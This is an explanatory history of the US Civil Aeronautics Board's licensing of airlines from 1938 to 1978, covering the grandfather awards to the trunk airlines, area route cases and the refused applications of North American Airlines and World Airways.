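# The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Forty-Year Ban on New US Trunk Airlines

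## The 1938 Act, the Board and the first airline licences

The Civil Aeronautics Board was the federal agency that controlled the business side of American air travel from 1938 to 1978. It was called the Civil Aeronautics Authority until 1940 (this report uses "the Board" for both). Anyone who wanted to carry passengers, freight or mail by air between states needed a licence from the Board, formally called a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". Each certificate named the places the airline could fly between. The Board also controlled fares, mergers and withdrawals from routes. Congress removed most of these powers in 1978, and the agency closed on January 1, 1985.

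Throughout those forty years, a small group known as the trunk airlines held the main domestic routes. They had certificates for those routes because they were already flying when the U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) became law. Sixteen of them lasted, and the last of these received its certificate in January 1940. From then until the eve of deregulation, the Board let no other airline into the group. In *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, Levine (1976) counted no additions and ten survivors, the other six having disappeared through mergers.

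Stated more loosely than that, the claim is false, because the Board did admit airlines of other kinds. From the 1940s it licensed local service airlines to serve small cities and feed passengers to the trunks. Supplemental airlines, earlier called nonscheduled or irregular, worked outside the scheduled system, and the Board later limited them to charters. Intrastate airlines flew within one state and so escaped its economic control, though not federal safety rules. These companies mattered, but they stayed small beside the trunks, which in 1978 still flew more than nine-tenths of the seat-miles that the trunk and local service airlines offered between them. (A seat-mile is one seat flown one mile, whether or not anybody sits in it.)

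No law forbade a seventeenth trunk airline or set a maximum number. The Act made the "ban" possible, and the Board produced it case by case. Many critics have called it regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The origins and wording of the Act partly show how much of it Congress intended.

### Airmail, crashes and the request for regulation

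American airlines of the early 1930s depended heavily on Post Office contracts to carry mail. In 1934, after a Senate investigation of those contracts led by Hugo Black, President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled all of them and ordered the Army to fly the mail. TIME's *Transport* column reported twelve deaths in eleven weeks. The airlines got the business back some months later, but on one-year contracts under a new bureau of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, and they were "never certain where their next meal ticket was coming from". An airline that bought aircraft on the strength of such a contract risked not having it renewed.

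Passenger traffic was growing fast, but the industry was still losing money. In 1936 the scheduled airlines left the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which manufacturers dominated, and formed the Air Transport Association under Colonel Edgar Gorrell. The purposes that TIME's *Transport* column listed for the new body were mostly administrative, covering schedules, credit, advertising, buying power and engineering data. The list did not include federal regulation, but lobbying for it became one of the association's first activities.

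Crashes made the request more urgent. Several killed well-known people and damaged flying's reputation. The biggest airlines ran what little air traffic control existed, and other operators treated it as voluntary. TIME's *Transport Safety Search* reported the argument over who was at fault. Eugene Vidal, the government's air commerce director, conceded that radio beacons and lights were inadequate but denied that his inspectors were negligent. Jack Frye, the president of the airline TWA, complained that Vidal's bureau had changed its beacons without informing the airlines. Gorrell wanted the government to join the operators in providing more weather stations, beacons, research and staff, at an estimated cost of $14 million. None of these measures required limiting the number of airlines.

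The case for limiting competition began with the airlines' difficulty making money. According to Levine, entry was relatively easy, the promise of flying attracted newcomers, and the carriers had tried since 1930, without success, to make all the existing firms profitable. The Depression had meanwhile made Congress sympathetic to any industry that wanted relief from competition, and it had just given such relief to road transport. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 placed interstate truckers and bus companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, required new operators to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity, and entitled firms already operating to one. Levine writes that the airlines needed no other model, and concludes that Congress passed the 1938 Act largely at the industry's urging, to protect existing carriers from new ones.

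Officials also argued that secure profits would make airlines safer, because airlines fighting for survival would cut corners and those with secure businesses would not have to. Tom Hardin, who chaired the federal Air Safety Board, made this argument in the April 15, 1940 issue of the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal*, when the domestic airlines had just completed twelve months without a fatal accident. Hardin said that before the Act, airlines had been forced to compete, sometimes to a dangerous extent. He said that almost the first thing the new agency did was to assure them that "those who refrained from dangerous competitive practices would be protected". He thought that assurance was all the airlines had needed.

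The accident figures printed beside Hardin's remarks only partly support them. In the year to late March 1938, the domestic airlines had four fatal accidents, which killed 42 passengers and crew. The following year, which included the first seven months under the Act, they had five, with 28 deaths. The year after that they had none, over more than 87 million miles. If the true rate had still been five a year, the chance of a year with none would have been less than 1%, so something had probably improved. But the government had finished modernising its lighted airways in July 1939, and Hardin credited accident investigations with changes to aircraft design and to the operating procedures of nearly every airline. One good year is not enough to separate those causes from the calming effect of less competition. His testimony is more valuable as evidence that the regulator promised the airlines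 protection in its first months.

The politicians who drafted the law were acting on their own concerns as well as at the industry's behest. According to TIME, Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada first wanted to put the whole industry under the Interstate Commerce Commission, while Representative Clarence Lea of California proposed an independent aviation bureau. Neither bill made much headway for several years because the Post Office and the Department of Commerce both stood to lose from centralisation. The White House wanted control kept near the President for national defence, but McCarran wanted aviation out of the White House's reach. The final Act mostly followed the administration, with one safeguard from McCarran that let the President dismiss the agency's members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The agency had five members, no more than three from one party, who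 served six-year terms after the initial staggered appointments. None could own stock in an aviation company.

### The certificate and its two tests

The economic part of the Act began by prohibiting airlines from engaging in "air transportation" without a certificate in force. The term covered flights between states, flights overseas and abroad, and any carriage of mail. It also covered a flight between two places in one state if the aircraft passed through airspace outside that state. Flights that stayed inside one state and carried no mail needed no certificate, a narrow gap that the intrastate airlines later used. National Airlines' route from Daytona Beach to Miami lay wholly within Florida, but National carried mail on it and held a certificate for it.

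An applicant filed in writing, the Board posted notice, and any interested person could lodge a protest. A public hearing followed, and Congress told the Board to dispose of the case "as speedily as possible". An airline already on the route could use its protest to argue diversion, meaning that the new service would take traffic and revenue from it.

An applicant had to pass two tests, fitness and necessity. It had to be "fit, willing, and able" to perform the service properly and to obey the law and the Board's rules, and the public convenience and necessity had to require the service. If the Board found both, it had to issue a certificate for all or part of what the applicant wanted; "otherwise such application shall be denied". A company could improve its fitness with better managers, more capital or newer aircraft. But necessity was a judgment about the market, so an applicant with excellent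 pilots and plenty of money could still fail because the Board believed that the route had enough service already. The burden of proof was also on the applicant, because the Board could not grant a certificate if it was undecided on either test.

Congress did not define public convenience and necessity, but it gave the Board a declaration of policy listing six considerations to treat as being in the public interest. The Board was to encourage and develop an air transport system suited to commerce, the Postal Service and national defence; to assure the highest degree of safety and foster "sound economic conditions"; to promote adequate and economical service at reasonable charges, without "unfair or destructive competitive practices"; to regulate air commerce in the way that best promoted its development and safety; and to encourage civil aeronautics generally. The list also included competition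 "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of the system. The Board, which decided who could fly, therefore also had a duty to promote the industry.

The competition clause made competition a means and left the amount to the regulator. The Board could therefore cite it to admit new carriers if it thought a healthy system needed many rivals, or to turn them away if it thought a few strong carriers were sounder. The Board recognised this discretion early. In a decision of December 1939, printed in the January 15 issue of the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940), it observed that the courts had never definitely defined the standard it had to apply. It reasoned that statutes of this type required the agency to use reasonable judgment, based on its knowledge of the industry and the guidance in the Act, to decide whether a project was in the public interest.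 It then quoted the Act's declaration of policy. The case was easy. TWA wanted to carry mail on routes from Kansas City through Chicago to Newark and Pittsburgh, where it could already carry passengers. The Postmaster General certified that the mail service was needed, and Braniff Airways, a competitor, intervened but offered no direct evidence. TWA got its amendment four months after applying.

Airlines already in business did not have to show necessity. Under the grandfather clause, an airline could claim a certificate for the routes it had been flying if it had operated continuously from May 14, 1938, until the Act took effect one hundred days later, on August 22. Interruptions beyond the airline's control did not count against it. The Board was to issue the certificate "upon proof of such fact only", unless the service had been inadequate and inefficient. An airline had until late October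 to apply and could keep flying while it waited.

In return for those hundred days, the airline received a nearly permanent certificate. An ordinary certificate had no expiry date. The Board could amend or suspend it if the public convenience and necessity so required, but could revoke it only if the holder had committed an intentional violation and had also failed to obey an order to comply within a reasonable time. The holder could not transfer it without the Board's approval. Congress added that no certificate conferred an exclusive right to any airspace, airway or landing area, so a trunk airline had no legal monopoly over its routes. The necessity test, which any later applicant would have to pass, protected it from new competitors.

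### Fares, exit, mergers and mail pay

Once an airline had a licence, the Board supervised most of its commercial activity. Every airline had to file its fares, charge exactly what it had filed and give thirty days' notice of a change. The Board could suspend a new fare for up to 180 days while it investigated. If it found a fare unjust or unreasonable after a hearing, it could set the lawful fare, or a maximum or minimum, so it could stop airlines from charging too little as well as too much. When setting fares, the Board had to consider both the need for service at the lowest cost and "the need of each air carrier for revenue" sufficient to provide adequate service under honest and efficient management.

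Airlines also needed the Board's permission to abandon all or part of a route. The Board first had to hold a hearing and find that the withdrawal was in the public interest, and towns that stood to lose their flights could object. An airline that could not drop an unprofitable stop often covered the loss with profits from other routes, a practice known as cross-subsidy.

The government subsidised airlines through mail payments. The Board set the rate that the Post Office paid each airline, taking into account how much the airline needed, beyond its other revenue, to maintain and develop its service. A weaker airline could therefore receive more than a stronger one for carrying the same mail the same distance, provided the Board thought its management honest, economical and efficient. This system differed greatly from the one-year contracts of 1934.

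The Board also reviewed mergers, shared directors and most agreements between airlines. Its approval exempted the parties from the antitrust laws as far as necessary to carry out what it had approved. The agreements that airlines had to file included those for "preventing, or otherwise eliminating destructive, oppressive, or wasteful competition", which suggests how far Congress was prepared to let them cooperate under supervision.

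The Act set a different default for new airlines than for mergers and agreements between airlines. The Board had to refuse a new airline unless it found the service necessary. It had to approve a merger unless it found the merger inconsistent with the public interest or with the section's conditions, the main one being that a merger could not create a monopoly that restrained competition or jeopardised another airline. It had to approve an agreement unless it found harm to the public interest or a breach of the Act. When in doubt, the Board had to keep newcomers out and let existing airlines combine. Under these rules, even a cautious regulator with no bias would tend to see the number of airlines shrink. The shrinkage alone is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, though this does not show that the Board was neutral.

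Two limits on the Board's powers had large effects. First, Congress barred the Board from using a certificate to restrict an airline's right to add or change schedules, equipment, accommodations and facilities. As Levine points out, the Board therefore could not restrain competition in capacity or service, so airlines that could not undercut each other's fares could still add flights and offer roomier cabins. Second, the Board could limit its own reach by exempting an airline or class of airlines from the economic rules if enforcing them would be an undue burden, because of the limited extent or unusual circumstances of the airlines' operations, and would not serve the public interest. The nonscheduled airlines first operated legally under this kind of exemption.

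An airline needed a safety certificate as well as an economic one. From 1940 a separate administrator did most of the safety work, while the Board investigated accidents and for some years wrote the safety rules. The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* kept the Board and created the Federal Aviation Agency. Congress carried the economic provisions into the new law "without significant change", in Levine's words, including the text that had permitted twenty years of closed entry.

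### The grandfather awards

The Board worked through 23 grandfather applications between February 1939 and March 1941, starting with Delta's, and refused three. It saw no reason to certificate Railway Express Agency, a freight forwarder that sent goods on other companies' aircraft. It refused Airline Feeder System, on the east coast, and Condor Air Lines, in the San Francisco Bay area, because their service had been interrupted and their finances were weak. Condor had applied for the route between Alameda and Monterey (Civil Aeronautics Authority, *Civil Aeronautics Journal*, April 1, 1940).

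Twenty applicants received certificates, but four soon dropped out. Tri-State Aviation had authority to carry freight in Maryland, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, but it never started service and lost its certificate in 1943. Mayflower Airlines had flown to Cape Cod and the nearby islands before the Act but never flew under its certificate, which passed to Northeast Airlines in a merger in 1944. TWA took over the operation of Marquette Airlines, which flew between St. Louis and Detroit, in August 1940 and bought the airline in December. Wilmington-Catalina Airline, which belonged to the Wrigley family, flew two small amphibious aircraft from the Port of Los Angeles to Catalina Island until the war stopped it in 1942. The other sixteen became the trunk airlines.

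| Trunk airline at the award (later name) | Date of award | Seat-miles in 1948, millions | Position at the end of 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | February 25, 1939 | 352 | Independent |
| Mid-Continent | March 7, 1939 | 159 | Merged into Braniff, 1952 |
| Continental | March 9, 1939 | 116 | Independent |
| National | March 14, 1939 | 256 | Independent |
| Northwest | March 14, 1939 | 683 | Independent |
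| Chicago and Southern | March 17, 1939 | 216 | Merged into Delta, 1953 |
| Inland | March 28, 1939 | 46 | Merged into Western, 1952 |
| Western Air Express (Western) | April 7, 1939 | 196 | Independent |
| Pennsylvania-Central (Capital) | April 21, 1939 | 563 | Merged into United, 1961 |
| American | May 9, 1939 | 2,242 | Independent |
| United | May 22, 1939 | 1,844 | Independent |
| Boston-Maine (Northeast) | May 31, 1939 | 108 | Merged into Delta, 1972 |
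| Eastern | June 9, 1939 | 1,678 | Independent |
| Transcontinental & Western Air (TWA) | June 16, 1939 | 1,907 | Independent |
| Braniff | July 18, 1939 | 358 | Independent |
| Canadian Colonial (Colonial) | January 9, 1940 | 95 | Merged into Eastern, 1956 |

Airlines counted as trunks because they had been flying in the summer of 1938, whatever their size, and several were tiny. In November 1939, according to the Civil Aeronautics Authority's monthly traffic figures, American carried 53,030 passengers and Continental carried 656. American, United, Eastern and TWA together carried three-quarters of all domestic passengers. In 1948 American still offered almost fifty times as many seat-miles as Inland.

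Certificate holders had a growing market. Domestic airlines carried about 1.9 million passengers in 1939, 41 percent more than the year before, and still had empty seats. In November their load factor, the share of available seat-miles filled by paying passengers, was 55 percent. The same publication credited the Act's economic provisions with giving the carriers "stability" and described their prospects for sound expansion as the best in the industry's history.

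The companies inside the class could still compete for routes, including each other's. In September 1938, National applied to extend its Florida route from Daytona Beach to Jacksonville, both of which were already on Eastern's line from Newark to Miami. Eastern applied for other routes within Florida. In March 1940, as the Civil Aeronautics Authority reported, the Board approved National's extension of about ninety miles and turned Eastern down. The decision took eighteen months, but it let a small airline into a market that one of the four largest already served, so even at the start the Board did not treat every existing route as closed.

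### Why the counts differ

Writers on the period give different numbers of trunk airlines, usually because they have counted different things. Those who give sixteen are counting the grandfathered airlines that went on flying. Those who give nineteen are counting all the passenger airlines that received grandfather certificates, including Mayflower, Marquette and Wilmington-Catalina; adding the freight carrier Tri-State makes twenty. The monthly traffic tables of 1939 and 1940 list seventeen domestic operators. They include Marquette and Wilmington-Catalina, which were still flying, and omit Canadian Colonial, presumably because its main route ran to Montreal. Nineteen was also the original number of local service airlines, a different group that had shrunk to eight by the late 1970s.

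By the end of the period, six mergers had reduced the sixteen trunks to ten: American, Braniff, Continental, Delta, Eastern, National, Northwest, TWA, United and Western. Counts of eleven also include Pan American World Airways, the country's best-known international airline. Pan American was larger than many trunks and as old as most of them, but it had flown no domestic routes in 1938, so the grandfather clause gave it none within the continental United States.

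## How applications from new airlines were refused

Ascik (1978) reported in *Airline Deregulation* that 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, often to fly new routes at lower fares, and that the Board had granted none. Ascik was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, while Congress was debating deregulation, and gave no source or breakdown for the number. The figure does not separate sound companies from hopeless ones, or applicants that lost after a hearing from those that never got one, so it cannot show how many good airlines the public missed. The lack of approvals is better evidence than the number of applications, because it means that no applicant of any quality became a trunk airline in nearly three decades. Newcomers could enter other parts of the business, and by Ascik's count 86 had done so since 1938.

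An application could fail at several stages between filing and court review, and at most of them the Board did not have to find anything wrong with the applicant.

### Filing and waiting

An applicant first needed a hearing, and the Board decided when to hold it. At the hearing, the applicant had to prove that it was fit to operate and that its service was necessary. The airlines that protested the application had no such burden.

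Applicants could wait years for a hearing. The Denver Service Case began when TWA applied in 1945 to add Denver to its transcontinental routes, but the conference to organise the hearing did not take place until February 1953, according to *North Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1957), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Eastern had a similar complaint about its application to extend a route from Chicago to Minneapolis and St. Paul, which was eight years older than a competing proposal that the Board took up first.

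The Board also kept large airlines waiting, including TWA and Eastern, two of the four largest trunks. But delay hurt newcomers more. TWA could keep earning money from the rest of its network while it waited for its Denver route. A company without a certificate had to rely on charters, flights within one state or continued support from its investors, and it could hardly buy aircraft for a route it might not receive for eight years, if ever.

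In the early 1970s the Board made much broader use of its power to decide when to hear applications. It stopped taking up most applications for new routes, a policy that became known as the route moratorium. The Act required the Board to move speedily but set no deadline, and an applicant still waiting for a hearing had no decision to challenge in court.

In October 1975 the Ford administration proposed deadlines for the Board's decisions. Its *Aviation Act of 1975* (1975), a bill that Congress did not pass, would have given the Board sixty days to set a domestic application for hearing or dismiss it on the merits. The Board would have had ten months from filing to decide, or twelve if the case raised a major issue, with thirty more days in extraordinary circumstances. It would have had eighteen months to clear applications already pending when the bill became law. If it missed a deadline,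 the applicant would automatically have received the certificate it had asked for. Under the existing law, an applicant could not fly the route until the Board decided, and the airlines already on the route kept their passengers.

### The area case

When the Board did take up an application, it normally considered it together with all the others for routes inside a region it had defined, in what it called an area proceeding. The Supreme Court approved this method in 1950. The method had the advantage that two airlines that wanted the same route could argue their cases against each other, and the Board could look at the region as a whole.

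These cases grew enormous. The Great Lakes-Southeast Service Case, on flights between the Midwest and Florida, attracted 42 route applications from ten airlines. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, gave the rest of the figures in its 1959 ruling, *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd*. Five other airlines and 40 civic bodies intervened, and another 42 parties took a limited part. Witnesses and lawyers spent eight weeks on the evidence, and the record ran to 29 volumes and 16,000 pages. The Board had fixed the boundaries of the case by November 1955 but didn't issue its opinion until September 1958, and the court upheld it a year later. A large airline could treat this as a normal cost of business, but for a small charter operator it must have been a serious expense with a poor chance of any return.

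The western edge of the area ran from Chicago through Indianapolis and Louisville to Atlanta. The Board moved the line west to include Chattanooga and Tallahassee but still left out Nashville, which wanted better service to Florida. The court accepted the exclusion because the Board had to keep the hearing to a manageable size.

An applicant could sometimes insist that the Board hear its application together with its rivals'. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), a dispute between two radio stations that wanted to broadcast on the same frequency, the Supreme Court held that an agency must hear two applications together if granting one would rule out the other, because the second applicant's hearing would otherwise be meaningless. Lower courts extended the principle to air routes where the traffic could support only one of the proposed services. In *Delta Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics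 Bd* (1955), the D.C. Circuit called it "a rule of substance and not a mere prescription of form".

The rule that competing applications must be heard together helped applicants less in practice than its wording suggests. The excluded airline had to prove that the two services could not both survive, and harm to its prospects was not enough. Eastern wanted its Minneapolis application heard in the Great Lakes case, because the Board's plans would let Northwest fly from Minneapolis through Chicago to Miami. The Board allowed Eastern to argue the point, but Eastern offered no evidence on it, and the Second Circuit rejected its claim for that reason. When Eastern had first challenged the boundaries of the case, in 1956, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the petition because an order grouping applications was not a final order. An applicant that thought the Board had drawn a case unfairly therefore had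 to go through the whole proceeding before a court would consider the complaint.

Hearing the applications together also meant that a newcomer now had to prove it was better than every rival, and most of its rivals already had routes. A trunk airline that served cities beyond either end of the disputed route could promise through flights and fill its seats with passengers from the rest of its network. Northwest could carry people from Minneapolis to Miami on one aircraft, with a stop at Chicago, while an airline with no other routes could offer only Chicago to Miami.

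National Airlines, itself a small trunk, objected to this kind of advantage in a case about flights between Dallas and the west coast. National wanted to fly from Houston through Dallas to the coast, but the Board had left its application out of the case. Two of the applicants in the case, Delta and Braniff, already had routes running east from Dallas. The Board answered that such an advantage was "inherent" in an applicant's existing routes and "a rather common situation in new route cases", according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Nat'l Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1957). The Board was right about this, and it made sense to value convenient connections, but the airlines with 1938 routes usually started ahead in the competition for new ones as a result, and each award increased their lead in the next case.

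### From the hearing to the Board's vote

A Board official called an examiner took evidence at the hearing and wrote an initial decision, which was 378 pages long in the Great Lakes case. The parties could then argue before the Board's five members, who made the actual decision, so a newcomer could persuade the examiner and still lose. The intervening airlines could oppose the application at both stages, and they needed only to leave the Board in doubt to defeat it.

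The Board also gave members of Congress extra time to speak during oral argument in the Great Lakes case, and several of them preferred Northwest for the route from Chicago to Miami. One of the losing applicants was Capitol Airways, which had no certificate and flew mostly military charters under an exemption from the Board. (It was a different company from Capital Airlines, one of the trunks.) Capitol asked the Second Circuit to appoint someone to find out whether Northwest had arranged the speeches. The court refused, and held that the speeches were not undue influence even if Northwest had asked for them. An airline that already served many cities presumably found it easier to get political support than a charter company did.

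About two months after the argument, the Board announced its awards in a press release. Six months later it published its reasons, with the awards unchanged. Eastern complained that the opinion merely justified what the members had already decided. The Board replied that the evidence in area cases was so complex that it had to reach a tentative decision, draft an opinion from it and then vote again. The court accepted this explanation but was careful not to endorse the press releases.

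Nobody outside the Board can know how far the members would have changed their minds while the opinion was being drafted. Eastern's complaint is at least a reason to read these opinions with some caution, because the stated grounds for refusing a newcomer may not have been the members' actual reasons.

### The arguments that defeated newcomers

The incumbents' most direct argument was diversion, the loss of their passengers to a new airline. Suppose an airline carried 100,000 passengers a year on a route and expected a newcomer to take 20,000 of them. It would lose a fifth of its revenue there but save very little unless it canceled flights, since an aircraft with more empty seats needs the same crew and almost as much fuel. The airline could then tell the Board that the loss would weaken its finances and endanger the routes with fewer passengers that it supported with profits from this one.

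A low-fare applicant could reply that cheaper tickets would attract people who now drove or stayed at home, so most of its passengers would not be taken from other airlines. That might well be right, but it was a forecast about fares that nobody yet charged on the route, while the incumbent could use its own traffic figures. The applicant also bore the burden of proof, so it had to make the more convincing case with more speculative evidence.

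Airlines did not always succeed in blocking competitors by arguing that they would lose traffic. In the Great Lakes case, Eastern objected to new competition on three sets of routes and lost on all of them. The Board let Northwest fly between Chicago and Miami, which Eastern and Delta already served, Delta between Detroit and Miami, and Capital to Miami from Cleveland, Pittsburgh and Buffalo. It found that Eastern would not lose substantial revenue and that the Chicago-Miami market could support three carriers "on an economic basis". The Second Circuit thought the evidence was sufficient. The argument still had enough force in general that the Senate Commerce Committee addressed it in its 1977 reform bill. According to Ascik, the bill would have declared that taking traffic from another airline was not in itself contrary to the public convenience and necessity.

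A second argument was that the existing airlines already provided enough service. Here the law also left the Board more room to allow competition than the newcomers' repeated defeats might suggest. Eastern complained that the Board had never properly found its service inadequate, but the court ruled that no such finding was needed. In a 1953 case about international telegraph companies, the Supreme Court had held that an agency could treat competition as desirable in itself if it relied on its knowledge of the industry and not on a general belief in competition. The Board had decided that more competition was desirable on air routes with sufficient traffic, which was enough to meet that standard.

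The Board could therefore have used busy routes to admit new trunk airlines, and the courts would probably have let it, but it chose to give those routes to existing trunks. Levine found that the Board's certificates allowed no more than two or three potential competitors in all but a handful of markets. The Board could turn down a new airline because a route had too few passengers to share or, if the route was busy, because an existing trunk wanted it.

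The Board preferred the trunks partly because many of them needed the money. Levine describes a policy of using fares and route awards to protect ailing airlines. The Act gave the Board some grounds for this, because it tied mail payments to an airline's need. A profitable new route could reduce the amount a weak trunk required from the government, but only if the trunk received the route instead of a newcomer. The policy saved public money, at least while the Board was right about which airlines were worth protecting. But no newcomer could compete on those terms, however good its proposal.

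Newcomers also had difficulty showing that they could run a scheduled airline. The obvious proof was experience, but getting it generally required the certificate they were applying for. They could carry charters or fly within a single state, as Capitol had done in Tennessee for a year up to July 1955, but neither was the same as running a network between states. A few airlines got the experience by flying schedules that the Board had not authorised. The Board then questioned whether they were "willing" to obey the law, which was part of the fitness test.

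### Losing without a finding on fitness

In the Great Lakes case, Capitol applied for the routes from Miami to Chicago and Detroit but lost to Northwest and Delta. It appealed, pointing out that the Board had never decided whether Capitol was fit or whether the public needed its proposed service. Capitol argued that the Act's clause on granting certificates required the Board to answer both questions for every applicant.

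The Second Circuit instead read the clause as a list of the findings the Board needed to grant a certificate, which did not apply when the Board refused one. Once the Board had good reasons to prefer Northwest and Delta, it did not have to make further findings about the applicant it rejected. The court relied on earlier decisions, including the one against North American Airlines.

Deciding a case without ruling on every applicant's fitness was a sensible way to save work when there were ten applicants, but it meant that the Board might never consider whether a newcomer was fit. After years of litigation, Capitol had no official answer on whether it was a competent airline and nothing definite to correct before it tried again. The practice also makes the history of the period harder to judge, because the Board's refusals do not show which companies were unfit.

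The courts gave limited help to applicants whom the Board had refused. They reviewed whether the Board had followed the statute and fair procedure and whether substantial evidence supported its findings, but not whether they would have chosen the same airline. With 16,000 pages of evidence and several plausible applicants, the Board could usually find support for its choice.

### North American Airlines

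North American Airlines had perhaps the best commercial record of any applicant, but it had built much of that record illegally. Its four partners, Stanley Weiss, James Fischgrund, Ross Hart and Jack Lewin, came from two Californian companies founded after the war, Standard Air Lines and Viking Air Lines. Both were irregular airlines, which could sell individual tickets only if they did not fly a route regularly. In July 1948 Standard, Viking and a third company asked the Board for permission to fly scheduled services, which they were already doing. The Board refused that October, and revoked Standard's authority in 1949 and Viking's in 1950 for knowingly operating as scheduled airlines.

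The partners then built a business that was harder to shut down. By 1953 they controlled five small irregular airlines through stand-in owners. Other companies they owned sold the tickets, kept the accounts and leased out the aircraft. The group spread its flights across the five airlines so that each could look irregular on paper, while the public bought tickets from "North American" on a regular timetable. One of the airlines had no office, telephone or employees of its own. The Board prohibited this sort of pooling, and also prohibited common control of several airlines without its approval.

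North American offered passengers cheap coach travel with fewer comforts. It put 80 seats in a DC-4 that had originally carried 50 to 55. The Air Transport Association, the trade body of the scheduled airlines, calculated in 1954 that the group had a load factor of 87.8 percent, against 64.5 percent for the trunks. In 1955 North American made an operating profit of $1.16 million on sales of $15.5 million. Northeast Airlines, one of the small trunks, took in about $10.1 million that year and needed a government subsidy to make a profit of $148,000.

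The trunks could fairly reply that North American flew mainly the more profitable long routes. The Board set fares at a constant amount per mile, although a long flight costs less per mile than a short one, and it expected the trunks to use the surplus from long routes to support short ones. North American's critics accused it of cream-skimming, meaning that it took the profitable business and left others with the obligations. So its profits do not prove that it was more efficient than Northeast by anything close to the difference in their accounts. But they show that many people wanted a cheaper and more crowded flight, and that an airline outside the trunk class could supply it on a considerable scale.

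On April 3, 1953, the group applied for extensive new routes, including one from San Francisco to New York through Los Angeles, Denver, Chicago and other cities. It asked the Board to combine the application with the Denver Service Case and other area cases already under way. The Board agreed, but to do so it split the proposal for one transcontinental airline into several proposals for regional routes. The section between Los Angeles and Chicago went into the Denver case, the section east of Chicago into the New York-Chicago Service Case, and another part into a third case.

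A year later North American objected. Its rivals in the Denver case already held routes east of Chicago and St. Louis, so winning the Denver route would let them fly through to the east coast, while North American's own eastern section was in another proceeding. On April 29, 1954, it asked the Board either to add that section to the Denver case or to exclude through service from the east. By then the parties had exchanged exhibits and the Board had given notice of the hearing. The Board refused because the request was late and would greatly enlarge the case.

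The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in January 1957. Under a Board rule in force since September 1952, an applicant had to request consolidation by the time of the prehearing conference unless it had a good reason for delay. The Board had already excused North American once, by accepting its original application after that conference, and the terms the group objected to had been in the order since the previous summer. The group was mainly to blame for its own delay, but the ruling left it arguing for a national airline in a hearing limited to the middle of its route.

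On the merits, the applicant argued that air travel now required a new passenger trunk airline and that nobody else had its experience of low-fare coach flights. The examiner replied by citing an earlier decision, the Transcontinental Coach-Type Service Case, in which the Board had recognised the benefits of coach service but had not concluded that granting certificates to the companies offering it would be in the public interest. So even if a newcomer showed that the public wanted cheap seats, the Board could agree and still leave the existing trunk airlines to provide them.

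The examiner also described the Board's basic problem as how "to increase competition while strengthening existing carriers to be self-sustaining". An award to a small existing trunk could do both, while an award to a new trunk could only increase competition. The Board gave routes to Continental and Western largely because it wanted to strengthen them, and it judged that North American's service would be less "effective" than what other airlines could provide. Better aircraft or lower fares might have helped North American on effectiveness, but they could not have made it one of the existing carriers that the Board was trying to strengthen.

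Finally, the Board said it could not find North American "willing" to obey the Act and its regulations, given the group's past violations. North American replied that the Board was counting its violations and ignoring those of other applicants. The court upheld the refusal without settling this dispute, because the Board had also found that the chosen airlines would serve the public interest and North American would not. North American had lost a similar appeal over the New York-Chicago case four months earlier.

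The court relied on reasons that could also have been used against a law-abiding coach airline. Otherwise, North American's case would be a poor test of how the Board treated newcomers, because the company had spent years evading the Board's orders and any licensing agency might have refused it for that. One senator compared giving the group a certificate to giving a bootlegger a liquor licence after Prohibition on the grounds that he had been so efficient.

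Meanwhile, the Board had revoked the group's operating authority on July 1, 1955, after an investigation of more than two years. The partners had offered to close the airlines in 1954, but the Board rejected the offer, partly because the partners could easily buy others. The group kept flying while it appealed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation in December 1956, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 1957. The last flight landed at Burbank in early June. By then the group had arranged to lease its fleet of DC-6Bs to Eastern.

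### World Airways

World Airways was a supplemental airline, with certificates to fly charters across the United States and to most of the world. In 1967 it had sought permission to run cheap scheduled flights across the country. On April 2, 1975, still without a scheduled route, it applied again. It planned to connect Newark and Baltimore with Oakland and Ontario, near Los Angeles. It would use these secondary airports, put many seats in each aircraft, fill them and charge $89 one way. It also intended to keep flying charters.

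The Board dismissed World's application without a hearing on January 23, 1976, nearly ten months after World had filed it. It decided that the law did not allow it to give a scheduled certificate to an airline that held a supplemental one. It therefore did not consider whether World was fit, whether passengers needed an $89 flight or how much traffic the trunks would lose.

The Board's reasoning depended on amendments that Congress made in 1962, when it created certificates for supplemental airlines. These amendments prohibited the Board from giving a supplemental certificate to an airline that already held a scheduled one, but did not address supplemental airlines applying for scheduled routes. The Board argued that Congress had clearly meant to create two separate classes of airline, and that it made no sense for a company's right to hold both certificates to depend on which it obtained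 first. It asked how provisions denying certain benefits to supplemental airlines would apply to a company that held both. It also cited its pre-1962 policy of keeping the two kinds of authority separate.

When World appealed, seven of the ten trunks and Pan American intervened. Oakland's city and port authorities and its chamber of commerce also intervened, because they wanted the amendments interpreted to let an airline hold both certificates.

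World won its case in the D.C. Circuit. In *World Airways, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1976), the court found no convincing evidence that Congress had meant to shut out a whole class of potential competitors. The only express limit on who could apply for a scheduled route was that the applicant had to be a United States citizen, a term that covered American companies. Congress had barred scheduled airlines from the supplemental business to protect that young industry from domination by powerful rivals. The Board had conceded this, but was now using the same clause to protect the trunks from a supplemental airline.

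The court also addressed the Board's worry about the order of certificates. If a new company applied for both certificates at once, the Board could choose which to consider first, and should choose in a way that served the purpose of the 1962 law. Congress's wish to stop supplemental airlines from selling individual tickets without regulation was no reason to shield the trunks from a supplemental airline that had shown in a full hearing that its service was in the public interest. When it drafted the amendments, a House committee had said that if a route was chronically short of seats and only another airline could solve the problem, the Board should certificate one in the ordinary way.

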